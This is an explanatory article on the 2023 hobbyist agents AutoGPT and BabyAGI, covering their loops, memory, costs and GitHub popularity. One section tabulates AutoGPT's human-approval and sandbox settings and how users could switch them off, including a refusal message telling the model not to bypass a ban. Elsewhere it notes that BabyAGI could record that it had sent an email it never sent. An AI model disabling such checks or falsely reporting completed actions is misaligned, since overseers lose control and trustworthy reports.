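# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the 2023 wave of hobbyist language-model agents

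## Background: GPT-4, its API and the first looped agents

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are two open-source programs from the spring of 2023 that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person writing each prompt. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, wrote AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Neither worked for OpenAI, but both built on GPT-4, which the company had trained to answer questions and released on 14 March 2023. Both published their code within three weeks of the release. The programs drew an enormous following but mostly failed at the real work people gave them.

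### What one call to a model does

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Given a passage, called the prompt, it predicts a likely next word, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on a web-scale collection of documents, according to its release announcement, *GPT-4*. A model with only this training is awkward to use, because in ordinary documents a question can be followed by many things besides an answer. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4 further on human feedback, using people's judgements of sample replies to push the model toward answering in the way they preferred. The model stops after each answer. It has no task between prompts and does not learn from what happens in the meantime.

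Most people used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. Programmers could also use it through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets a program send prompts to the model, which stays on OpenAI's servers, and receive its replies. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone with a key can send prompts from any program, up to the rate limits, which at launch were 200 requests and 40,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI receives the prompts but not the program that generates them, so it can judge the program's purpose only from their text.

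OpenAI's models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and the company bills by the token. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that one token is about three quarters of an English word. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of reply. Its context window, the most text it could take into account in one call, was 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. A version with a window four times as large cost twice as much per token, and OpenAI gave only limited access to it. A call that filled the smaller window cost about 25 cents, which was trivial for a single question, but a program that filled it a hundred times cost its user about 25 dollars, much of it for rereading text the model had already been given.

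GPT-4 also could only write text. If it wrote "search the web for cheap flights", no search would follow. A tool is a function, such as running a web search or saving a file, that the surrounding software carries out when the model's output calls for it. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a tutorial by the makers of a popular library for linking model calls together, shows how much depends on tools. It runs BabyAGI once without any, and the program draws up a list of tasks but gets no concrete results when it tries to carry them out.

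### From a call to a loop

On 15 March 2023, a day after GPT-4 came out, the designer and writer Jackson Greathouse Fall announced on Twitter that he had given the model a $100 budget and asked it to earn as much as it could. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* (2023) preserves the tweet, in which Fall wrote that he would serve as the model's "human liaison" and buy whatever it told him to. Other people took up the idea under the name HustleGPT. Mollman's *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (2023) reported that Fall's audience grew from fewer than 4,000 followers to more than 96,000 in a few weeks.

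In this arrangement the model planned and a man carried out the plans. A program can do some of his work in a loop. It reads the model's reply, runs the search specified there, pastes the results into a new prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until something stops it.

One of the earliest traces of AutoGPT is a message log from the prototype, preserved in a GitLink mirror of the project's code as *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*. The opening prompt names the model "Entrepreneur-GTP" (sic), sets its sole goal as increasing its net worth, and requires it to decide everything without help from the user. It also lists a dozen commands and prescribes a format for replies, with one slot for a command and others for the reasoning behind it. The model requests a Google search on simple and profitable online businesses, and the results come back as the next message.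 It then requests a summary of the top result, stores the summary, and tries a command that does not exist, "Evaluate and select ideas". After receiving an error message, it soon passes the choice to another copy of GPT-4, which selects blogging with affiliate marketing.

The log contains everything that separates an agent from a model that answers questions, though it shows no sign of any money. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own next action and using tools. Here the prompt states the goal, the model chooses the actions, and the results go back to the model. The scaffold, all the software around a model that makes it an agent, consists of the loop, the prompts, the memory and the tools. The memory is only text, which the log's prompt limits to 6,000 words, about what GPT-4's context window could hold. Whatever the model "commits to memory" reappears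 at the bottom of a later prompt.

Richards may not yet have had a working loop. The error message is in capitals the first time and in lower case the second, and the brackets around the stored memories change from one prompt to the next. Software would normally be more consistent. If Richards was typing the program's side of the exchange by hand, the prototype was close to what Fall was doing in public that same week, but it used a stricter format that a program could later read.

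OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy likened one GPT call to one instruction on a computer in a tweet of 2 April 2023, which Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces. He wrote that calls "can be strung together into programs". On this view, the model is a component of a program written by whoever strings the calls together.

### Richards and AutoGPT

Richards studied game development at Edinburgh Napier University and graduated in 2020, according to AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*, a conference biography. He had run his own studio, Significant Gravitas, since 2018, according to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*. The studio brought video-game technology to customers outside the games industry, including government ecological centres and defence contractors.

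In OpenUK's interview *A Fireside Chat* (2024), Richards explained the thinking behind AutoGPT. He thought that a language model's ability to predict the next word was a reasonable imitation of a single "thought", and that traditional programming techniques, especially those from games, could chain such thoughts into a "mind". Game techniques are relevant because a video game runs in a loop: the program reads the state of its world, decides what each character does next, updates the world and starts again.

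That account dates from a year after the event, and the first version of the program had a more practical aim, which was to make money. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gives 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, as the creation date of the AutoGPT repository (the online folder that holds the project's code), and lists "entrepreneur-gpt" among its former names. On 30 March, the date most accounts give for the release, Richards tweeted a new demonstration and told readers that they could now give the AI any task they liked. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, says Richards uploaded the code that day, but the repository was already two weeks old and few people had noticed it.

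To run Auto-GPT, as Richards then spelled the name, users needed little more than the programming language Python and an OpenAI API key, according to the early README (the instructions that accompany the code). OpenAI was gradually admitting developers to GPT-4's API from a waitlist, so the README also gave a setting that let people without access run the program on the older and weaker GPT-3.5. The project had no research budget, and the README included a request for donations because a full day of development could easily cost $20 in API fees. OpenUK's *Case study* (2024) dates the company that now bears AutoGPT's name to July 2023 and gives Richards's age at the time of writing as 26.

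Richards had a political reason for giving the code away. He told OpenUK that if a corporate giant developed such software in secret, it would keep the software to itself and use it to automate expensive jobs. The argument dates from when the program was first spreading. ETCentric quoted a tweet at the time that said AutoGPT could save people from mass job loss caused by closed-source AI.

### Nakajima and BabyAGI

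Nakajima was a partner at Untapped Capital, a small fund that invests in startups. He described himself to Kahn as primarily an investor, not a software developer, and he was new to GitHub, the site where both men published their code. But he had used language models before. In a talk transcribed in Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, he recalled that he started building on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, around August 2022 and made some tools that the fund used internally.

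Nakajima got the idea from HustleGPT, in which people used ChatGPT as a "co-founder" that wrote business plans and marketing copy. He wondered whether he could automate the whole process and have GPT-4 run a company by itself. Fast Company Middle East reports that he set out to automate some of his routine work as an investor, such as researching new companies, by copying his own day: start on the first item on the list, add new tasks as they come up, and reorder the list at night. The two accounts differ on the program's purpose, but they are compatible if the first describes his ambition and the second his method.

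Nakajima shared the result on Twitter on 28 March 2023 as the "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent". A friend who saw the post called it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can, and the name stuck. Nakajima told Kahn that he realised only then that the system would work better as an agent for general tasks than as an automatic startup founder. He cut the code down and put it on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as created at 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was the afternoon of 2 April in Seattle.

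Nakajima wrote in the project's description that the published version was 140 lines long, including 105 lines of working code, and that he did not mean to imply that it was AGI. The original BabyAGI wrote tasks and answers to them but did not act on the internet. Other developers soon made versions that could take actions.

### Model, access and loop

A system like these needs a capable model, access to that model, and a loop around it. The model developer, the company that trains the model, decides what it can do and which requests it tends to refuse. The developer also decides who gets access, as long as the model stays on its own servers. OpenAI set the waitlist, prices and rate limits for GPT-4, and could also end access, as it did when it removed GPT-4 from the API on 23 October 2026. Any downstream developer, meaning anyone who builds software on a model that someone else trained,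 can write the loop. An investor who was new to GitHub had written one in about a hundred lines.

GPT-4's autonomy seems to have depended on both OpenAI's model and the software that hobbyists wrote around it. OpenAI shipped a model that answers and stops, and within two weeks hobbyists had it setting its own tasks. Nakajima and Richards could have written a loop sooner, because Nakajima had been building on OpenAI's models since August 2022 and Richards described AutoGPT as the culmination of many earlier projects. The programs that made their names came only after GPT-4, which suggests that the better model made the attempt seem worthwhile. This is weak evidence, as HustleGPT arrived in the same fortnight and would have given people the idea anyway.

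Later events are a better guide to whether the model or the software held agents back. If it was the model, the same simple loop should start to work once someone puts a stronger model inside it, and progress would depend mostly on the companies that train models. If clumsy software was the problem, better scaffolds should have got useful work out of GPT-4 itself. OpenAI could also stop people from using GPT-4 by cancelling their keys, but this could stop agents only while there was no comparable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. In April 2023 the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that future agents might run on free models as capable as GPT-4.

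## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked, step by step

The code of the two programs is a better guide to what they could do than the demonstrations on Twitter. Richards's first draft of AutoGPT's loop was about 150 lines long. It sent GPT-4 a fixed prompt, printed the reply, and waited for a person to type something before repeating. It had no code to carry out the model's commands.

The draft also miscalculated how much of the conversation to send. It subtracted the prompt's length in characters, which was more than 2,000, from a limit of 2,000 tokens. Because the result was negative, the Python code left out the earlier conversation until it was hundreds of messages long, so GPT-4 would have started afresh at every step.

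A later draft raised the limit to 6,000 and added a function that extracted the command from the model's reply and ran the matching code. The code for each command was a placeholder. If GPT-4 output the command for a Google search, the program did no search and returned only the text "Executing Google Search with term" and the search term. The prompt listed a command named `memory_add`, but the code recognised only `commit_memory`, so GPT-4 would have got an error if it had used the command name in the prompt.

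By early April, Auto-GPT was running real web searches. Its README from that time includes advice for users whose searches failed with "error 429", the code a website returns to a visitor who sends too many requests.

### One cycle of AutoGPT

In a version from later that spring, AutoGPT began by asking the user for the AI's name, its role, and up to five goals. It saved the answers in a file and offered to reuse them the next time. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a small example in which the name is Story-GPT, the role is to write stories, and the only goal is "write a short story about flowers". The poster had reconstructed the prompt and spent a night running it through GPT-4, doing the program's part by hand and finding bugs and missing commands.

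The program pasted the user's answers into a template, so a user who wanted a story about flowers sent almost the same text as one who wanted a profitable business. The role was followed by fixed instructions. One read "Your decisions must always be made independently without seeking user assistance", and another called for "simple strategies with no legal complications". The goals came next, then the constraints, the list of commands, the resources, some advice on performance ("Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient") and the format for replies.

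With the default settings, the list had 20 different commands. The model could request a Google search, ask a question about a web page, write or delete files, run a Python program, generate an image or post a tweet. It could also start another GPT agent and give it a task. Two other commands let it do nothing or declare the task complete. The prompt gave each command's name and the arguments it needed, such as a file name and the text to put in the file, and the scaffold contained a matching function for each command.

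The model had to reply in JSON, a common text format in which every piece of data has a label, so that a program can find it. For the story about flowers, a reply might look like this invented one:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I can write this story without research.",
    "reasoning": "The goal is small and needs no facts.",
    "plan": "- draft the story\n- save it\n- finish",
    "criticism": "I should avoid a predictable ending.",
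    "speak": "I am going to write the story now."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "write_to_file",
    "args": {"file": "flowers.txt", "text": "The tulips opened late ..."}
  }
}
```

Only the last part, the command, made the program act. The program showed the thoughts to the user and kept them in the conversation, where the model could read them at the next step. In Richards's drafts the command came before the thoughts. A language model writes from beginning to end, so in that format it chose the command before writing its reasons. The later version put the thoughts first, so the written reasoning could affect the choice. The change took a few lines in a text template, and anyone with a copy of the code could have made it.

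Next, the program had to parse the reply, or split it into its labelled parts. A missing bracket or a stray sentence before the JSON was enough to make this fail, so the program tried removing tab characters, correcting common mistakes, and discarding everything outside the outermost pair of brackets. If none of this worked, it made another call to a GPT model, sending the broken reply with the correct format and asking for a repaired version. If that also failed, it reported the error to the model and carried on. A commenter on *auto gpt open sourced disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the same problem with OpenAI's plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other software. The commenter had found that reliable results required extra prompts to force the model's output into the right format, and that the prompts became bloated.

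Once the program had a valid command, it printed the command and waited for the user. Typing `y` approved the command, and `n` ended the run. Typing `y -5` approved that command and the next four, which the user had not yet seen. If the user typed anything else, the program did not run the command and passed the user's words to the model as feedback. The procedure in the README from early April was clumsier because users had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after every action. Users could skip this stage by choosing continuous mode when they started the program.

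The program then ran the command and added the result, such as the text of a file or a list of search results, to the conversation. If the command failed, the program added an error message instead. If the model had made up a command, the program replied that the command was unknown and referred the model to the list of commands. The loop continued in all these cases.

### What the model could remember

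After each step, AutoGPT joined the model's reply, the result and the user's input into one text and stored it. AutoGPT's April README describes a file on the user's computer as the default store, with the databases Pinecone and Redis as alternatives. The program searched this store by vector retrieval. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To find relevant texts, the program turned the current text into a vector too and fetched the stored texts with the closest vectors.

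For the next call, AutoGPT put together the fixed prompt, the date and time, and up to ten stored texts, chosen for their similarity to the last nine messages. It introduced these texts with the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". It then added as many recent messages as would fit and ended with a standard request: "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above". According to a comment in the code, the request came last because the material in the middle could distract the model from choosing the next step.

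All of this had to fit within a default limit of 4,000 tokens, of which the program reserved 1,000 for the reply. The fixed prompt and the memories could take up 2,500 of the other 3,000, which left as little as 500 tokens, or about 375 words, for the recent conversation. The program added messages from newest to oldest, stopping at the first one that did not fit. If the newest message was a long page of search results, it could be too big to include, and then the model received none of the recent messages. The same results were in the memory store, but they reached the model only if they ranked high enough there and were short enough to fit.

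The 4,000-token limit suited GPT-3.5, which by this version ran the main loop by default, although the README had introduced AutoGPT as "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment". The `--gpt4only` option switched the loop to GPT-4 but did not raise the limit, so a user who changed nothing else paid for GPT-4 and used about half of its context window. AutoGPT therefore lost some earlier context because of its scaffold, and better programming could have reduced this loss without any change from OpenAI.

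### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI had no commands and no approval step. The user gave it an objective and a first task, and the program kept a queue, an ordered list of tasks from which it always took the first. Each round had three calls to the model:

1. The program sent the objective and the first task, with the introduction "You are an AI who performs one task based on the following objective". The reply counted as the task's result, and the program stored it in a vector database, originally Pinecone.
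2. It sent the objective, the result, the task just finished and the tasks still on the list, and asked for new tasks.
3. It sent the whole list and asked for it back in a better order.

Then the program took the new first task and started again. Nakajima named the three calls the execution agent, the task creation agent and the prioritisation agent, but they were three prompts to one model, and only the program as a whole was an agent.

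This division of labour let the program fit into 105 lines of working code. It needed no JSON and no functions for searching or saving files. It split the model's reply at the line breaks and treated each line as a new task, so any introductory line, such as "Here are the new tasks:", was also added to the queue.

BabyAGI used a vector database, but its memory was limited. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with LangChain's own library, contains the code for retrieval. Before each task, this code finds the five stored entries that best match the objective and adds the names of those past tasks to the prompt, but not their results. Because it searches with the objective, which never changes, and not with the current task, a task about the plot of a story and a task about its title would get the same five names unless a closer match had been stored in between. Nakajima's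 own description of the execution prompt mentions only the instructions, the objective and the task.

A result reached the model once more, in the call that created new tasks. After that, the model could preserve a finding only by writing it into the name of a new task. For example, "Write the opening scene, in which Rosa finds the tulips cut" preserves a plot detail that "Write the opening scene" leaves out.

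Without tools, BabyAGI could not complete a task such as emailing a florist. The model could write the email, or write that it had sent it, and the program would store either answer as the result. LangChain wrote in its guide that BabyAGI could "generate and pretend to execute tasks". LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* kept the task list and added tools for carrying out the tasks.

### A short story about flowers, twice

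The goal from the forum post, a short story about flowers, is a useful test of both designs because GPT-4 could write the story in a single reply without either program, so any extra steps came from the loop.

A good AutoGPT run could take two steps. The model wrote the story to a file, and after the program confirmed the save, the model replied with `task_complete`, which shut the program down. But only the model could decide that the story was finished, and parts of the prompt encouraged it to keep working. One line of the performance advice was "Constructively self-criticize your big-picture behavior constantly", and every reply had a slot for criticism. A model that criticises its ending will probably rewrite it, and can then criticise the new version too.

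AutoGPT could also get stuck repeating commands it had forgotten. Suppose the model searches for the symbolism of flowers and gets a page of results too long to fit into the next prompt. If the retrieved memories don't include the search either, the model sees its goal and a list of commands but no sign that it has already searched, so the same search is as sensible as it was the first time. Errors could also cause loops, since a model that kept asking for a command that did not exist would keep getting the same message. The code did not compare new commands with earlier ones, so it could not detect repetition. In the default mode the user could notice the problem and type feedback, but in continuous mode there might be nobody watching. Users soon reported loops of this kind.

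BabyAGI's problem was that its list could fill with tasks that served the objective but did little to complete it. Suppose its first task is to draw up a plan for the story, and the model proposes choosing a flower, inventing a character, outlining the plot and writing a draft. The second call turns these into tasks and the third puts them in order. The program then starts on the task of choosing a flower, and the model picks the tulip. Asked for new tasks, it might suggest researching the history of tulips, deciding on their colour and finding a Dutch name for the heroine.

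Each round removes one task from the list and adds new ones. If it adds *k* on average, a list that starts with one task has 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) tasks after *n* rounds. With three new tasks a round, 21 are waiting after ten rounds and 101 after fifty. The list shrinks only if the model adds fewer than one task per round on average, which is unlikely because the prompt asks for new tasks every time. Reordering helps because it may move "write a draft" to the front, but it doesn't remove the other tasks. Once the draft exists, the program goes on to the next task, because no step checks whether the objective has been met.

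The later versions contain some evidence that developers saw this as a fault. LangChain's version stops when the list is empty or after a maximum number of rounds. Nakajima went further in BabyCatAGI, a successor of about 300 lines. According to E2B, a company that provides infrastructure for AI agents, BabyCatAGI created its tasks only once, at the start, and then worked through them, so the list could not keep growing. It also had a search tool and recorded which tasks depended on which, so that a task could use the relevant earlier results. But the program could no longer change its plan in response to what it found, which had been the main attraction of BabyAGI.

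### What fifty steps cost

At GPT-4's launch prices ($0.03 per thousand tokens in, $0.06 out), a step that sent 6,000 tokens and received 500 cost

6 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.18 + $0.03 = $0.21.

Fifty such steps cost $10.50, of which $9 was for input. The program had to resend the name, goals, commands and reply format at every step. If these took up 1,000 tokens, sending them 50 times cost $1.50.

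This was far too much to pay for a story about flowers, since a direct request to GPT-4 with a 50-token prompt and a 700-token story cost a little over four cents. For a task that would take a person an afternoon, $10.50 would have been cheap if the program completed it. But the user could not know in advance whether it would, and a run that kept repeating itself cost as much per step as one that made progress. At two steps a minute, an unattended loop of this size would have cost about $25 an hour.

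The later version was cheaper because its default limit was lower. With GPT-4, a step with 3,000 tokens in and 500 out cost $0.12, or $6 for 50 steps, and GPT-3.5 cost a small fraction of that. Part of the saving came from sending the model less of its own history, which made it more likely to repeat itself. These figures exclude the cost of repairing broken JSON and of calls by other agents.

BabyAGI's prompts were shorter, but it made three calls for every task. If each call had used 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens at GPT-4's prices, a task would have cost about 14 cents, and 50 tasks about $7. The published script used GPT-3.5 by default.

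### The limits in the code, and how to remove them

Richards and the other contributors gave AutoGPT fairly cautious settings, so it was not fully autonomous by default. Users could change each setting.

| Limit in AutoGPT | Default | How a user could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | On | Start with `--continuous`, or answer `y -1000` |
| Maximum number of steps in continuous mode | No maximum | Nothing to remove; users had to add one with `--continuous-limit` |
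| Ban on commands to the computer's operating system | On | Set `EXECUTE_LOCAL_COMMANDS` to `True` |
| Files only in one folder, the "workspace" | On | Set `RESTRICT_TO_WORKSPACE` to `False` |
| Ban on downloading files | On | Start with `--allow-downloads` |

Approval mattered most, since it let a person review the model's chosen action before it took effect. It was also the easiest to give up. A user who chose continuous mode saw a warning, under a red heading, that the mode "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not normally authorise. The program then started without asking for confirmation. The code also included a two-line script for starting in continuous mode. Answering `y -1000` let the model take a thousand actions without further approval, and the program showed no warning.

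The step limit applied only if the user set one, because its default value was zero, which the code treated as no limit. Without one, a run in continuous mode ended when the model marked the task complete, the program crashed, or the user pressed Ctrl+C. LangChain's reimplementation of AutoGPT keeps the comment "Discontinue if continuous limit is reached", but the line beneath it only counts the steps, without stopping the run.

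The ban on operating-system commands was more solid. While it was in force, the program left those commands out of the prompt, and if the model tried one anyway, the code blocked it. The refusal message ended with "Do not attempt to bypass the restriction," which could only help if the model followed it. This suggests that a contributor thought the model might look for a way around the ban, even though the programs had trouble finishing much simpler tasks at the time.

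The folder restriction lasted into later versions, and AutoGPT's user guide explains how to lift it with one setting. Users could also weaken the limits by running the program with administrator rights, which would let any mistake affect much more of the machine. A LessWrong commenter had watched someone do this because the program would not work on their computer otherwise.

BabyAGI had fewer safeguards than AutoGPT, and needed fewer because it could only write text. It had no approval step or step limit. Nakajima warned in the README that the script ran continuously and could use the API heavily, and asked people to "use it responsibly". If someone added tools to the code, the program would use them without approval unless that person also wrote an approval step.

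The most effective limit on spending was outside both programs. In AutoGPT's README, Richards advised users to set a spending limit on their OpenAI API keys, so that OpenAI could refuse further calls even if the loop was still running. Users chose the amount themselves, and the README's disclaimer also placed all the risk on them, including responsibility for obeying the law. As of May 2026, AutoGPT's official documentation still included continuous mode, with the same warning.

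OpenAI could easily have recognised AutoGPT from its calls, because the program's prompt was so distinctive. It would have had much more trouble telling whether a person was approving the actions, because the request for the next command was identical either way. When a user typed `y`, the program stored the phrase "GENERATE NEXT COMMAND JSON" among its memories, and the phrase might appear in a later prompt. This was weak evidence that a person was approving each action, because the program stored the same phrase at every step after a user typed `y -1000`, which approved 1,000 actions in advance.

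BabyAGI soon added an option, `-l`, that let users replace OpenAI's models entirely with Llama, a language model from Meta, running on their own computers. Users had to find the model's weights themselves, and the README forbade them to post download links in the project's discussions.

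## Counting the spread: stars, copies, users and money

AutoGPT was free, and nobody had to register with Richards to run it, so he had no list of users. The fullest record of its spread is the stars on its GitHub page. A star is a public bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add with one click. GitHub stores the time of each star, so researchers can reconstruct how a project's popularity grew almost hour by hour.

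### AutoGPT's stars and forks

Changelog Nightly (2023), a newsletter that lists the repositories gaining the most stars each day, first featured Auto-GPT on 2 April, when it had 2,104 stars. It had gained 1,509 of them that day and the other 600 or so since the repository was created on 16 March.

Karpathy's tweet about "AutoGPTs" came the same day and probably brought in many of the newcomers. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reports that the tweet got 4,700 likes in ten days, while Richards's own demonstration of 30 March had about 10,600 views in two weeks. Many of the people who bookmarked the code had probably never seen the demonstration, since the repository already had 13,366 stars by 6 April.

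The repository gained about 2,000 stars a day over the next two days, and growth was much faster by the middle of the month. Changelog Nightly counted 6,870 new stars on 12 April, when the program's name was trending on Twitter, and 11,969 on 13 April. The runner-up among established projects on 13 April, a Microsoft library for training models, gained 3,593. Twitter's newly published recommendation algorithm had also gained stars quickly, reaching 39,101 by 2 April, a total AutoGPT passed on 13 April.

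*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses GitHub's records to compare 15 open-source projects for building agents. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, more than any other project in the data gained in a month, and 1,231 in its busiest hour. That month accounts for 61% of the stars it had by March 2026.

The later counts rise slowly. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Significant-Gravitas / AutoGPT* lists 161,310 stars for April 2024. An undated OpenUK profile of Richards gives "over 157k" and a world rank of 23rd, so it is probably from a few months earlier. On 1 November 2026, Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* ranked the repository 40th, with about 187,900 stars. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows 826 new stars in the 61 days to 27 November 2026, fewer than the repository gained in that one hour of April 2023.

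| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | 2,104 | not given | Changelog Nightly |
| 6 April 2023 | 13,366 | not given | Changelog Nightly |
| 8 April 2023 | 17,577 | not given | Changelog Nightly |
| 13 April 2023 | 50,278 | not given | Changelog Nightly |
| 30 April 2023 | about 112,000 | not given | calculated from Zhang and colleagues |
| April 2024 | 161,310 | 42,098 | Ecosyste.ms |
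| 2 September 2024 | 166,200 | 43,993 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 10 March 2026 | 182,405 | not given | Zhang and colleagues |
| 27 November 2026 | about 188,200 | about 46,800 | Trendshift |

A fork is a copy of a repository in another user's account, where that user can change it. AutoGPT had about one fork for every four stars in April 2024. Forking takes only a click or two. Most forks never led to a code contribution, since Zhang and colleagues found only 1,716 people who had contributed code to the original.

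AutoGPT's most recent stars are for rather different software, so the figures from April 2023 are the relevant ones for the original agent loop. According to AI Engineer, AutoGPT is now a platform on which users assemble workflows from ready-made blocks, with a paid hosted service, and the original program remains available alongside it as "AutoGPT Classic".

### What a star measures

*What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) reports that developers star a repository to show appreciation, to bookmark it or because they use it, and that these reasons often overlap. Only the last involves running the software. A person who read about AutoGPT on Twitter, starred it and never came back counts the same as one who starred it and ran it every night for a month, while people who ran it without starring it aren't counted.

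GitHub stars can also be bought. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe merchants who usually sell them in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star one another's projects, and companies that give presents in return for stars. They found the six million suspected fakes by searching GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns: accounts that starred one repository and then became inactive, and groups of accounts that starred the same set of repositories within short periods. But suspected fakes made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, and they surged in 2024, long after AutoGPT's surge in stars.

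Zhang and colleagues checked AutoGPT's stars and flagged a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the repository gained 50 or more. This flagged 30,655 stars, or 16.8% of the total, which they described as anomalous rather than fake.

That percentage looks worse than it is. Any project that goes viral will meet the third condition, and 110,803 of AutoGPT's stars arrived in hours busy enough to meet it. Across the repository's whole history, 27.6% of stars came from accounts with empty profiles. At that same rate, about 30,600 of the busy-hour stars would have come from such accounts, almost exactly the number flagged. So the test found no sign that suspicious accounts were concentrated in the bursts.

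Stars from new accounts are better evidence of buying, and AutoGPT had only 4,655 of them, or 2.6%. The figure was 27% for Langflow, a visual agent-building tool with the highest share of flagged stars in the study. A seller using older accounts could have evaded this test, but the simplest reading is that most of AutoGPT's stars came from real people who were curious about it.

### Copies in the browser

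Many people who were curious about the original could not run it, because they had to install it and get an API key. Other developers soon removed both steps by running the loop on their own servers behind a web page.

AgentGPT was probably the first of these hosted copies. *GenOs Index*, a monthly ranking by the venture capital firm Decibel, dates its repository to 7 April 2023, eight days after Richards's release. The release note for its first beta version, preserved in NewReleases' *github reworkd/AgentGPT v.0.1.0-beta*, describes it as an attempt at AutoGPT "directly in the browser" and links to a site where anyone could try it free. The note's exact date is uncertain, but the site was up by 18 April, when it launched on Product Hunt, where makers announce new products and visitors vote on them (*AgentGPT*, 2023).

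By then it had competitors. Godmode launched on 14 April, and its makers explained in Product Hunt's *Godmode* (2023) that "for most people, the terminal", the window in which programmers type commands, "is a suboptimal interface". Three days later a third browser version was Product Hunt's top product of the day, with 667 votes, according to hunted.space's *Autogpt by SamurAI*. The first hosted copy therefore appeared at most 15 days after Richards's release, and could have appeared little more than eight days after it if AgentGPT's site went up soon after its repository.

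These sites did not always host the whole program. AgentGPT's beta could think up tasks and write answers to them, but its makers said they were still working on long-term memory, web browsing and interaction with websites. Its first visitors got something closer to BabyAGI than to AutoGPT.

Programmers made copies for one another too. LangChain's team had rebuilt BabyAGI by the middle of April, so any user of their library could add the loop to another project by pasting in a few lines. Changelog Nightly listed loopgpt, a "modular" AutoGPT with 106 stars, on 19 April, and Camel-AutoGPT, a 53-star project in which two agents talk to each other, on 21 April. OneStepBabyAGI, listed on 16 April, was partly a joke. Its author asked why anyone would write so much code when a single call to GPT-4 might do.

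AutoGPT also had a separate repository for plugins, which gave it new abilities. Good First Issue's *Significant-Gravitas repositories* lists 3,804 stars for that repository and a last change on 11 October 2023, about six months after the peak. Larger projects such as MetaGPT followed the first copies. MetaGPT, which gives several agents different roles in a team, dates from June 2023 and had 65,424 stars by March 2026.

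AgentGPT, the hosted copy, attracted more stars than BabyAGI, one of the programs that inspired it. SourcePulse's *AgentGPT by reworkd* lists 35,471 stars and its *babyagi by yoheinakajima* lists 22,148, though neither count is dated. The public seems to have valued an easy way to try the loop at least as much as the original idea.

### Users and contributors

There appears to be no public count of how many people ran AutoGPT or BabyAGI, how often they ran them, or how many calls the programs made to OpenAI's API. OpenAI was in the best position to produce one because AutoGPT's prompt was so distinctive. Zhang and colleagues had no data on downloads or API traffic and left both to future work.

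The closest figures to a user count are for AgentGPT, made by Reworkd. The company gained more than 100,000 daily users in a week, according to a news summary reposted on thenote.app as *After AgentGPT’s success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents*. Reworkd's Srijan Subedi later wrote on Product Hunt that AgentGPT reached a million users "in just a few months", but the company's profile at Y Combinator, which funds young startups, gives a million as the total for all its earlier agent products.

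These are a startup's own figures, given without a definition of "user". The million may well include people who typed in one goal, watched the agent make a list and closed the tab. Still, the figures are better evidence of use than stars are, because a visitor to AgentGPT's site could start a loop within a minute. Even if only a tenth of the million did so, that would be 100,000 people, most of whom had probably never written a program that called a language model.

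The best evidence of sustained interest in AutoGPT is the work people did on its code. It had 1,716 contributors, or 9.4 for every thousand stars, compared with 41.2 for LangChain. Half of AutoGPT's contributors had held a GitHub account for more than eight years, but only 28% named an employer on their profiles, the second-lowest share among the 15 projects. This fits a project that experienced programmers worked on in their spare time.

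Zhang and colleagues followed everyone who first contributed to AutoGPT within 180 days of the repository's creation. A year after their first contribution, fewer than 35% had contributed again, compared with about 45% for LangChain. They argue that AutoGPT lost people because it came out before safeguards such as automatic stopping were standard in agent software. That may be right, but the data can't rule out that the craze drew in people who only wanted to take part once. LangChain's contributors often had products that depended on the library, so they had a reason to keep repairing it.

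The chat community was larger, with more than 50,000 members on AutoGPT's Discord group-chat server, according to OpenUK's profile. Joining is free and most servers have many silent members, so this figure too mainly measures interest.

### Money

In October 2023 Richards's company raised $12 million. Its investors included Redpoint, a venture capital firm, and it hired most of the project's maintainers, according to AI Engineer. The project had previously sought donations to cover $20 a day in API fees. The $12 million was a small sum for the field. Adept AI and Inflection AI, two startups building commercial assistants, had raised $415 million and $225 million by April 2023, Kahn reported.

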